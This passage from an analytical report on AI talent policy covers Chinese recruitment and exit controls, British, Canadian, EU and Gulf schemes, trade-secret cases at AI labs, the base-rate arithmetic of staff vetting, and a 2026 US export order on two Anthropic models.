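In exchange, many programmes set conditions on where the scientist lives. The China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese students to study abroad, requires them to come back and work in China for two years. Other schemes have let recruits keep a job abroad and spend part of the year in the country that pays them. It is much easier to persuade an eminent professor to do this than to move, but the country gets only part of her time.

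Governments often announce how many awards they have made, but this is weak evidence that a programme works, because some recruits would have come anyway and others may be no better than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs.

### The Thousand Talents Plan

China's central government launched the Thousand Talents Plan at the end of 2008 to bring in senior scientists from abroad. Cities soon added their own schemes. *The Evolution of China's Foreign Talent Policy* recounts that Beijing started one for overseas talent in 2009. Shanghai and Shenzhen also had programmes, so a returnee could sometimes choose between competing cities.

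The main plan often let recruits stay at their American universities while they also worked in China. According to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), this made the Justice Department suspect that the plan was being used for theft. The contract that Charles Lieber lied about came from this plan.

The Young Thousand Talents, a branch for younger scientists, required them to work in China full time. It recruited more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017. Each received a tax-free 500,000 yuan (about £60,000) and a start-up grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*.

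### Who accepted and who declined

The best evidence on any of these programmes comes from Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*. The paper covers scientists selected by the youth branch in its first four rounds, between 2011 and 2013, and compares 73 who turned the offer down with those who went to China. Times Higher Education puts the number who accepted at 339, while *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), puts it at 399.

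More than four in five accepted, but on average they were weaker candidates than those who declined. They had published 2.39 papers a year before the offer, compared with 2.93 for those who declined. Only 14% of those who accepted already had a faculty post abroad, compared with 89% of those who declined. These figures imply that about 97% of the scientists without a faculty post abroad went to China, compared with fewer than half of those who had one, whichever count of acceptances is used.

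We would expect this when a government offers everyone similar terms, because the offer is worth most to people who have no good alternative. The recruits still ranked in the top 15% for publications among young scientists in America with Chinese surnames, and more than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 science and engineering programmes. The comparison may make the programme look better than it was, because it leaves out established scientists who never applied.

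Shi and colleagues then matched each returnee with a similar scientist who had stayed at a university abroad. The returnees published 27% more papers, and the gain held in the most prestigious journals. They also published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the research group. Among scientists with similar funding and equally large teams, that ratio fell to 1.4, so funding and team size explain most of the advantage. Ambition may explain some of the rest, since a scientist who moves to another country to run a group probably wanted to run one more than her matched colleague did.

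The programme therefore achieved less than it was meant to. It brought back few of the best researchers, but it recruited good ones who were working in other people's laboratories and gave them their own. Stanford SCCEI notes that a shrinking share of American research grants goes to young scientists, which made recruiting them easier.

The finding applies only partly to frontier AI. Returnees did particularly well in chemistry and the life sciences, where researchers need equipment and many assistants, both of which China can supply. Researchers who train large models need advanced chips, which American export controls make hard for China to offer. A 500,000-yuan bonus that impresses a postdoctoral researcher would also mean little to most people at OpenAI.

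### Qiming

China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, while American prosecutors were investigating scientists. Two years later it quietly revived the scheme in a new format, under the name Qiming, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2023). Reuters relied on three people with knowledge of the matter and more than 500 government documents. Qiming offers home-purchase subsidies and signing bonuses that are typically 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The bonus equals one and a half to two and a half years' pay at OpenAI's median salary on recent visa filings, though an employee who also holds valuable shares in a lab would have to give up more than the salary.

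Nobody can say with confidence how well Qiming works. Shi and colleagues took the names of recruits partly from the Thousand Talents website, but Qiming avoids publicity and doesn't provide such a list. Its secrecy protects recruits from American investigators. It also makes it hard for an American lab to check whether an applicant has signed up, the problem Lyons described to the Senate.

Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" in which the city of Beijing would seek 1,000 leading scientists in AI and several other fields, mostly from the United States and Europe. The proposal may never be carried out, and Strider has a commercial interest in emphasizing the threat because it sells companies intelligence about this kind of recruitment.

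### A visa without a job offer

Most of these programmes are for Chinese scientists who live abroad, but in October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers of any nationality. China already had the R visa for highly skilled foreigners whom it specifically needed. K visa holders can arrive first and look for work afterwards (Takshashila Institution, *The Talent Pill, Red or Blue?*, 2025). The US has nothing similar, since even the O-1 needs an American employer or agent to file the petition.

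The K visa's usefulness is still unclear. The Beijing government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* says that holders may take part in business activities and in educational, cultural and scientific exchanges, which leaves unclear how they would move into an ordinary job. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* found that the announcement did not define the age limit and that applicants could hardly tell whether they qualified. It also notes that China gives few foreigners permanent status, while the United States issues about a million green cards a year. I know of no published count of K visas.

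Foreigners' interest in working in China has grown, but few of the jobs that Chinese companies offer them are there. Loo (2026), in *China got cool for foreigners. But can they find a job there?*, describes a Shanghai recruiter who was getting about 40 inquiries a day and found more than a hundred waiting one morning in July.

Results among AI researchers are poor so far. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way, according to a New York Times report in The Straits Times on Carnegie's study of conference authors. The ratio is a fair test of whether the K visa is achieving its purpose, although the visa had existed for only three months of that year. It doesn't measure Qiming's results well, because Carnegie classifies researchers by where they earned their first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate who returns from California doesn't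 count as a foreign recruit.

### Needing permission to leave

China has also begun trying to keep the researchers it has. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some engineers had to report foreign travel in advance. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that certain people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval for any trip abroad (republished in full by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). Officials had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists and managers at state companies, but the new rules also covered people in private firms and selected them by their importance to the country instead of by rank.

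In September Bloomberg reported that the rule now also covers the spouses and children of some executives in AI and semiconductors, who must get approval even for a short trip abroad. 黃 (2026) summarises the story in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The measures are not a general ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted person's relatives.

Both reports depend on anonymous sources, and the ministry that Bloomberg asked about the first report did not respond. I think their central claims are probably right, because they fit the earlier warnings and because China has acted openly in one related case. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing demanded that the companies undo the $2 billion deal. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving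 China during their investigation. The number of researchers who need permission is unknown.

Article 4 of China's new exit regulation, in force since September 15, lets ministries stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated by Sinocism, 2026). The law firm CMS says in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that this gives exit bans in technology cases an express legal basis. But 宋 and 管 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general requirement to seek approval. It therefore does not officially confirm the travel limits, though people sometimes cite it that way. An engineer who has broken no rule and still needs a permit for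 a holiday in Japan is subject to some other restriction, which the government has not published.

China's regulation makes it easier to keep exit bans secret. Under Article 6, officials must normally tell people in writing why they can't leave and how to appeal, but they can skip the notice if it might affect national security, so someone could first learn of a ban at the airport. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will know how widely China uses the rules only once there are cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

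Exit controls should work well against American attempts to recruit from Chinese labs, including IFP's Project Paperclip 2.0. A rule that keeps spouses and children in China could also make researchers abroad easier to coerce.

China's exit controls may discourage some of the researchers it wants back from returning. A researcher in California who is thinking of moving back now has to consider whether she could leave again, even for a conference. Bloomberg suggested that engineers in China might also go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to restrict. It is too soon to measure either effect. The stay rates in Carnegie's study are from 2025, before most of the restrictions were imposed in 2026.

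### Britain's visa and its vetting scheme

Britain has no exit controls and much less money than China. Its main offer is the Global Talent visa, which it introduced in 2020 for leaders and promising newcomers in research and technology. Applicants need a major prize or an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, but they don't need a job offer, and the number of visas is not capped. Holders can change employers freely and apply to settle after three or five years. On paper, these terms are better than any Lin Mei could get in San Francisco.

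The price of the UK visa makes it less attractive. In 2025 the application fee and compulsory health charge for a five-year visa, both payable in advance, came to about £5,900 for one adult and £21,000 for a couple with two children. A frontier lab would easily pay this, but the cost might lead a postdoctoral researcher to take a job in Germany instead.

The UK government's £54 million Global Talent Fund, announced in June 2025, lets selected universities and institutes cover relocation and research costs. It was meant to attract 60 to 80 researchers over five years, or £675,000 to £900,000 each. That is reasonable for a scientist with an established laboratory, but Meta has reportedly offered one AI researcher many times the value of the whole fund. The money can strengthen British universities, but they have little chance of outbidding an AI company with it.

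Britain recruits some foreign scientists but screens others. The Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign postgraduates to get a security certificate before they apply for a visa to study a sensitive subject. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other partners are exempt. The scheme began in 2007 out of concern about weapons of mass destruction. Ministers extended it to advanced conventional weapons in 2020 and to researchers in 2021.

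Refusals then rose from 128 in 2020 to 1,104 in 2022, according to Foreign Office figures that the Guardian obtained. Part of the rise must come from the wider scope, so it doesn't show that more dangerous people were applying. No one outside government knows how many of those 1,104 would have passed on anything useful to a foreign military.

ATAS is more targeted than America's Proclamation 10043 because officials consider what applicants will study as well as where they come from. But it has a similar gap, because the British government did not extend it to Global Talent visas, and it screens people before they arrive without checking what they can access once they work in a lab.

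### Why Google DeepMind stayed in London

Britain has one frontier AI lab, and recruitment policy had little to do with it. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, both Londoners, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, a New Zealander whom Hassabis had met at University College London. When Google bought it in 2014, many investors thought ambitious technology companies belonged in California, but Hassabis wanted to stay in London. The city had good universities and few other companies offering comparable work, so he could hire people who would have had several other offers in San Francisco.

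Legg's path supports a modest case for openness, since he came to London as a young researcher with a Swiss doctorate and without the reputation that talent schemes select for.

Since then DeepMind has come to employ many foreign researchers in Britain, and London has gained other AI offices and start-ups partly because DeepMind's staff are there. DeepMind can also retain staff through noncompete clauses, which California courts refuse to enforce. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of its British employees had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year after they left, while they received full pay. A year is a long time in this field, so the clause protects the lab's methods about as well as many security measures do, but some researchers bitterly resent it.

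Britain did not keep control of DeepMind, though. Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its American AI group, in 2023, and British ministers would have no say in an American order like the one to Anthropic.

### Canada, the European Union and the Gulf

Canada has made the most direct attempt to benefit from American immigration rules. In July 2023 it offered open work permits, which don't tie the holder to one employer, to 10,000 people who held H-1B visas in the United States. Applications reached the limit within two days, which shows there was demand, but an H-1B holder with no plan to move might well have applied as insurance against losing her job. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad.

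In May 2025 the European Union announced €500 million for Choose Europe, a campaign that runs until 2027. The 2025 round of its existing Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships drew 17,058 applications, 65% more than the year before, for roughly 1,650 places. So Europe could have many more researchers than it pays for. It is less clear whether they would work at the frontier of AI, because these grants place people in universities for about two years and don't buy them large numbers of chips.

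The Gulf states have money but few citizens with the relevant training, so they recruit almost all their AI researchers from abroad. The United Arab Emirates offers ten-year residence visas and opened a university in Abu Dhabi devoted to AI, with full scholarships. The country's Technology Innovation Institute released a model called Falcon in 2023 that for a time led a popular ranking of models with downloadable weights. Spending had brought a small country close to the front in such models within a few years, but it did not stay there, and Chinese companies now make the best ones.

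Saudi Arabia shows how a government can pay to make its country appear to have more talent than it does. The Spanish newspaper El País reported in 2023 that Saudi universities were paying scientists who worked elsewhere to name them as their main employer, which raised the universities' rankings. The number of the world's most-cited scientists who listed a Saudi institution as their primary affiliation fell by about 30% that year. Paid affiliations can distort any count of researchers by affiliation, including those that favour China or the United States, although the effect on the larger countries is surely small.

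### Should a middle power want its own researchers?

The countries in between often give dependence as their reason. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how suddenly an American decision can cut off their companies. A country with able researchers can keep its services running after such a decision by adapting a model with public weights to its own needs.

Researchers also help a government regulate a technology it doesn't own. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tested American models before their release. Without such staff, ministers would have to rely on the companies' claims about what the models can do.

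A common argument is that researchers move to where the computing power is, and Canada is the standard example. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto produced some of the work that started the present AI boom, and his student Ilya Sutskever then went to Google and helped found OpenAI. Canada had funded much of the early research, but no Canadian company could offer him what California did. The gap in equipment has widened since. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips, while a single American lab could by then have 100,000 or more.

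A researcher in London can run experiments on chips in Iowa. She has to work where the employer who pays for those chips has an office, but employers sometimes open offices where the researchers already are. Google set up a laboratory in Toronto around Hinton, and Facebook opened one in Paris in 2015. Some of the founders of Mistral, the leading French AI company, had worked in the Paris offices of American firms. So a middle power can host researchers without hosting the computers. It gets their taxes and start-ups but still depends on a foreign company for computing, the most expensive part of the work.

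The Gulf is starting with compute instead of recruitment. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. If researchers follow compute, they should start to move there. However, the most advanced chips need American export licences, so this approach also depends on the US government.

Most of these countries could therefore sensibly aim for a few hundred people good enough to test, adapt and teach, and perhaps to build something when an opportunity arises. This costs far less than a frontier lab and makes recruitment worthwhile even if the critics are right about compute.

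### Where the people America loses have gone

No government tracks what happens to the people it refuses, so the evidence comes from the countries that receive them. Each source covers only some of these people.

Among countries other than the migrants' own, Canada has most clearly benefited from American restrictions. The economists Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo found that the rise in H-1B refusals that began in 2017 increased skilled migration to Canada. This agrees with Glennon's finding that American multinationals moved jobs there, and with the finding that ethnically Chinese students who avoided American doctorates often chose other English-speaking countries. None of this work covers AI researchers separately.

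More Chinese scientists have also gone home. Xie and colleagues, who ran the survey of professors of Chinese descent, used publication records to track returns. Returns had been rising steadily for years among both junior and experienced scholars, and rose faster after the China Initiative began in 2018. When Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced that he was going back, an article thanking Donald Trump for sending such people home spread widely on Chinese social media. China was already attracting scientists back before 2018. The faster rise afterward is consistent with fear also playing a part, but the pandemic and the trade war happened in the same years.

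A 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers 356 contributors to seven DeepSeek papers. More than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in America returned to China, and how long they had stayed did not predict whether they returned. If the same were true of Chinese researchers generally, rules that keep students in America for two more years would do little to keep them there permanently. But this sample, like the one in the 2025 study, includes only people who ended up writing papers for DeepSeek.

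Students may be the first to change their plans. On Studyportals, a degree-comparison website, relative demand for American AI degrees fell 25% between the first seven months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, while interest in Chinese ones rose 88%, according to The PIE News. People who browse degrees may not apply for them, and the Chinese increase probably started from a small base.

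## Who has taken secrets from AI labs, and whether vetting would have stopped them

Most researchers who leave an American lab take only their skills and what they remember, but a few have also taken documents or are accused of doing so. The public record is short because labs gain little by announcing a theft and probably miss some. It includes one jury verdict, along with claims that have not been tried.

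### Google: a conviction

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential documents in May 2022. Over about a year he took thousands of pages on the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The documents could help a rival train models more efficiently, but they didn't contain the models themselves.

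Within weeks of the first copying, the head of a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. By 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious charge because prosecutors must show that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count.

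Google discovered most of Linwei Ding's copying more than seven months after it ended. In December 2023 its investigators asked him about some recent uploads, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any company information he still held. Later that month Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Staff then searched his older network activity and found the earlier copying. His lawyers argued at trial that Google had not treated the documents as secrets, since thousands of employees could open them. The jury rejected that defence, but if thousands of people did have access, Google could hardly have investigated each of them closely.

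### xAI: a civil suit

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who had just resigned. It alleged that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential material about its chatbot, Grok. xAI says he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor. Such an order protects a company while the court considers the evidence, and is not a finding of liability.

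xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring people to get at their former employer's secrets, which OpenAI denied. Judge Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not alleged enough about what OpenAI itself had done.

If xAI's account is right, the case is an ordinary Silicon Valley trade-secret dispute, in which one American company loses secrets to another, and it has little bearing on which country hosts frontier AI. But a lab that can't stop an employee from copying files before he joins a competitor across town can't stop one who is leaving for Beijing either.

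### OpenAI: a criminal charge

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that sweeps rooms for listening devices found one in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding the recorder about two days before the sweep in a room he was not authorized to enter, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer said the accusations seemed completely out of character.

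OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). By late November, prosecutors also alleged that he had uploaded files to an online storage service and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). Both can be true, because a lab has many confidential files that contain no weights, code or customer data.

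The dispute over jailing him before trial has mostly been about Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new Saudi AI venture, and that he replied he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. They also say a Saudi military official paid for the flight his wife and son took out of the country the day after his arrest. The defence answers that he had booked one-way tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the recorder. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that his lawyers also described him as weeks away from US citizenship. Planning to go home and listening to a job offer are legal, so this evidence bears more on whether he would flee than on what he did.

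In October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail, troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the whole bond, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The criminal complaint does not allege spying. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

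Alfozan's lawyers say prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that their investigation isn't complete (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). On November 25, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear the request on December 3 (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

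### Insiders and outside hackers

In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read staff discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. The New York Times reported the break-in more than a year later.

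Some model weights have leaked in ways that vetting the lab's own staff would not have prevented. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models.

An insider is a much better source of algorithmic secrets and practical know-how than a hacker, because she knows which few documents matter among hundreds of thousands and can ask a colleague why a method failed. But a hacker can work from abroad, attack many labs at once and fail repeatedly without going to prison. Hackers are therefore a greater danger to large files such as weights than to know-how, although moving a terabyte over a network gives a watchful lab some time to notice.

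How often hackers or employees succeed in stealing secrets from AI labs isn't public. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, keeps a list of publicly reported Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Nearly half of the 224 cases involved hacking. The list includes military and government targets, and it probably undercounts hacking, since a company can keep a break-in quiet more easily than a court case against an employee.

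Visa rules and vetting affect only insiders, so they can achieve less while hacking a lab is easier than recruiting an employee. Hacking may still be easier if most labs can't yet reliably stop skilled criminals. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to spend years cultivating an engineer if it can steal the same file remotely. As labs improve their network security, recruiting employees becomes more attractive and vetting becomes more valuable. But many break-ins begin when an outsider tricks an honest employee, and vetting questions about relatives and debts do nothing to prevent that.

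### What security clearances caught and missed

Governments have vetted people for secret work for far longer than AI labs have, and some of their worst failures involved people their investigators had already approved.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and a communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and became a British subject in 1942. He went to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team working on the atomic bomb, and he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium design. When the British security service, MI5, vetted him, it had a pre-war report that he was a communist, but it discounted the report, which had come from a Nazi consulate. It cleared him more than once because Britain needed physicists, and the Americans relied on the British clearance. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered Soviet messages that pointed to him.

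There was much less to find about Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and had almost no past to investigate when he joined Los Alamos at 18. Within the year, without having been recruited, he offered information to the Soviet Union because he feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on the bomb. The codebreakers identified him too, but he never stood trial because he confessed nothing to the FBI and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages.

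Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen began spying years after joining their agencies. Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators took years to examine his finances properly, even though he had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a government salary. Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied on and off from 1979 to 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had never given him a polygraph test or required him to disclose his finances in detail. The FBI caught him by buying his file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

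Clearance checks have also stopped people. Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied for a job at the CIA. The government arrested him in 2010 before he could start work. Officials may have had other information about him, but the screening at least let them prosecute him for lying about those contacts.

These cases can't show what share of spies vetting catches. Fuchs and Ames are famous because they passed vetting. Agencies turn down some applicants every year, and nobody knows which of them would have spied. The risk of being turned down must also keep some people from applying.

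*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), a study written for the Defense Department, found that two-thirds of the Americans who had spied since 1990 had volunteered. Spies in this period were also more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties, which gives some support to asking about relatives and contacts abroad in vetting. Because the study covered only Americans, it can't show whether foreign nationals are more likely to spy.

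### Which rules would have stopped whom

The three positions in the immigration debate imply different rules, and the cases are a rough test of those rules. The GATE Act's list, which senators wrote for the national laboratories, covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The table applies today's rules even to the wartime and Cold War cases.

| Person | Bar foreign persons | Bar nationals of the GATE Act countries | Bar all foreign nationals | Check before hiring |
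|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (convicted) | Only if he had no green card | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Former xAI engineer (alleged) | Depends on his status | Depends on his nationality | Depends on his status | Probably not |
| Alfozan (alleged) | No | No | Yes, until he became a citizen | Perhaps |
| Fuchs | Yes | No | Yes | He passed |
| Hall | No | No | No | He passed |
| Ames | No | No | No | He passed |
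| Hanssen | No | No | No | He passed |

Alfozan's lawyers say he has been a permanent resident since 2020, so a rule against foreign persons would not have covered him. A ban on all foreign nationals would have, but only for a little longer, since he had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

That broad ban does best of the nationality rules. Its one clear success among the historical cases is that it would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but the Manhattan Project would also have lost the rest of the British team and Enrico Fermi. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while Italy was at war with the United States.

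A review of foreign contacts might have raised questions about Alfozan. He had founded a non-profit to connect Silicon Valley's engineers with Saudi companies, and in an interview published in September he spoke of learning in Silicon Valley and taking those skills home. *OpenAI窃听案主角阿尔福赞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Business Insider for these details. A reviewer could have found most of this in an afternoon, but it's less obvious what she should have concluded, because thousands of loyal immigrants hope to help the country they came from. Saudi Arabia is also an American partner and isn't among the countries that the arms-export rules single out for scrutiny, so a lab that copied those rules might not have asked about his Saudi ties.

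Grading jobs by access would not have settled the matter either, because Alfozan worked on OpenAI's platform for AI agents and is accused of entering a room that his job didn't entitle him to enter. Physical security, one of the six elements of a technology control plan, did work, but it had limits. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) criticizes a continued breakdown in security because he could allegedly enter the room again on October 5, five days after the sweep. That may be too harsh, because the security team had already removed the recorder, and the cameras that filmed him checking for it gave investigators some of their best evidence.

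Ding's case is the strongest argument for continuing to vet employees after they are hired. The job offer, the start-up and the talent programme all came after Google had hired him, so a check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. A requirement to report outside jobs and foreign travel would have forced him to give up the start-up or lie about it. Companies can catch such lies. In December 2023 Google's entry records showed him at the office on days when he was in China, and he had spoken at a public event under his own name.

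Monitoring what employees copy, regardless of who they are, would have been the most useful safeguard against both Ding and the former xAI engineer. xAI alleges that the engineer took the files in his last days at the company, when any employer has reason to be alert. Such monitoring would not have stopped Fuchs, who understood the bomb and could have described it from memory.

### Five spies among 5,000 staff

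Suppose a lab employs 5,000 people, of whom five are spies, and checks everyone. The check catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 10% of innocent people. It would flag four of the spies and about 500 innocent people, so about one in 126 of those flagged would be a spy.

A screening test that looks accurate can still give poor results when spies are rare. The US National Research Council made this point in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, which assessed the use of lie detectors on government scientists. It imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a rather generous level of accuracy. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, about 1,600 innocent people also fail. If they set it to fail only about 40 innocent people, eight spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees,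 though it accepted that fear of the test might deter some spies or produce confessions.

A lab would check the 504 flagged people again before dismissing anyone, so the result depends on how accurate the second check is.

| What the lab does | Spies found, out of 5 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 5,000 once | 4 | About 500 |
| Repeats an equally accurate, independent check on those flagged | 3.2 | About 50 |
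| Fully investigates those flagged, catching 95% of spies and wrongly flagging 2% of others | 3.8 | About 10 |
| Checks only 200 people with sensitive access, if all five spies are among them | 4 | About 20 |

The second check removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but some spies get through it too. It works this well only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both cover relatives in China, Lin Mei will fail twice for the same reason, and the lab will learn nothing new. A full investigation uses different evidence, such as bank records and interviews with former colleagues. At 40 hours per person, investigating 504 people would keep about ten investigators busy for a year, which a rich lab could afford. The process would be harder on the people waiting for their results, many of whom would lose access to their own projects in the meantime.

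Limiting access to the secrets does more. If everyone has access, the chance that at least one of the five spies passes a single check is about 67%. If only 200 people have access and the spies are scattered at random among the staff, the chance that any spy is in that group is about 18% before any checks and about 4% after one check. Spies try to get the jobs with access, so the real chances are higher. But even if all five get those jobs, the lab has about 24 people to investigate instead of 504.

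The same arithmetic applies to a ban on foreign nationals. If 1,500 of the 5,000 are foreign nationals and, as in the earlier invented example, they are four times as likely as other staff to leak, about three of the five spies would be foreign nationals. The ban would remove those three along with nearly 1,500 innocent people, so it would catch fewer spies than the imaginary check and affect three times as many innocent employees. A second review couldn't correct these mistakes, because the ban doesn't depend on anything a review could discover.

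All these figures depend on how many spies there are, which no lab knows. With 50 spies among the 5,000, one check would catch 40 and wrongly flag 495 other people, so about one in 13 of those flagged would be a spy. Someone who believes the anonymous officials who describe American labs as thoroughly penetrated should therefore want more screening than someone who thinks there have been few cases beyond the three public ones.

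Training methods are harder to confine to 200 people. If 1,000 researchers need to know them, and all five spies are among them, a single check finds four of the spies and flags about 100 innocent researchers.

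## What happened when foreign nationals were barred from two Anthropic models

For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic worked under something close to the ban on foreign staff that some officials had suggested. The Commerce Department was trying to stop an AI model from helping hackers, not to regulate employment, but it used its power over exports, which applies to foreign persons wherever they are, including Anthropic's own employees.

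### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable was the public version, with safeguards that block many requests about hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether a customer in Paris or an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* cites a New York Times report that the White House gave the company less than 90 minutes to act. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both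 models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Many employees didn't know why this had happened. According to NDTV, managers first told some of them that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter dropping the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). So for four days a French engineer at Anthropic without a green card could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable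 5, the version with more safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

### A private letter in place of a public rule

Lutnick's first letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The export regulations allow the Commerce Department to use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish a draft for comment first, as it normally would before changing the regulations.

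The department uses these letters fairly regularly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually go to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment and concern particular customers in China. They often come before a public restriction on the same customers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered foreign persons everywhere.

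*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg News, quotes a demand for an "individually-validated license" and mentions threats of criminal and civil penalties. Companies apply for each employee separately, so a lab with 500 foreign persons on its research staff would presumably have had to file 500 applications.

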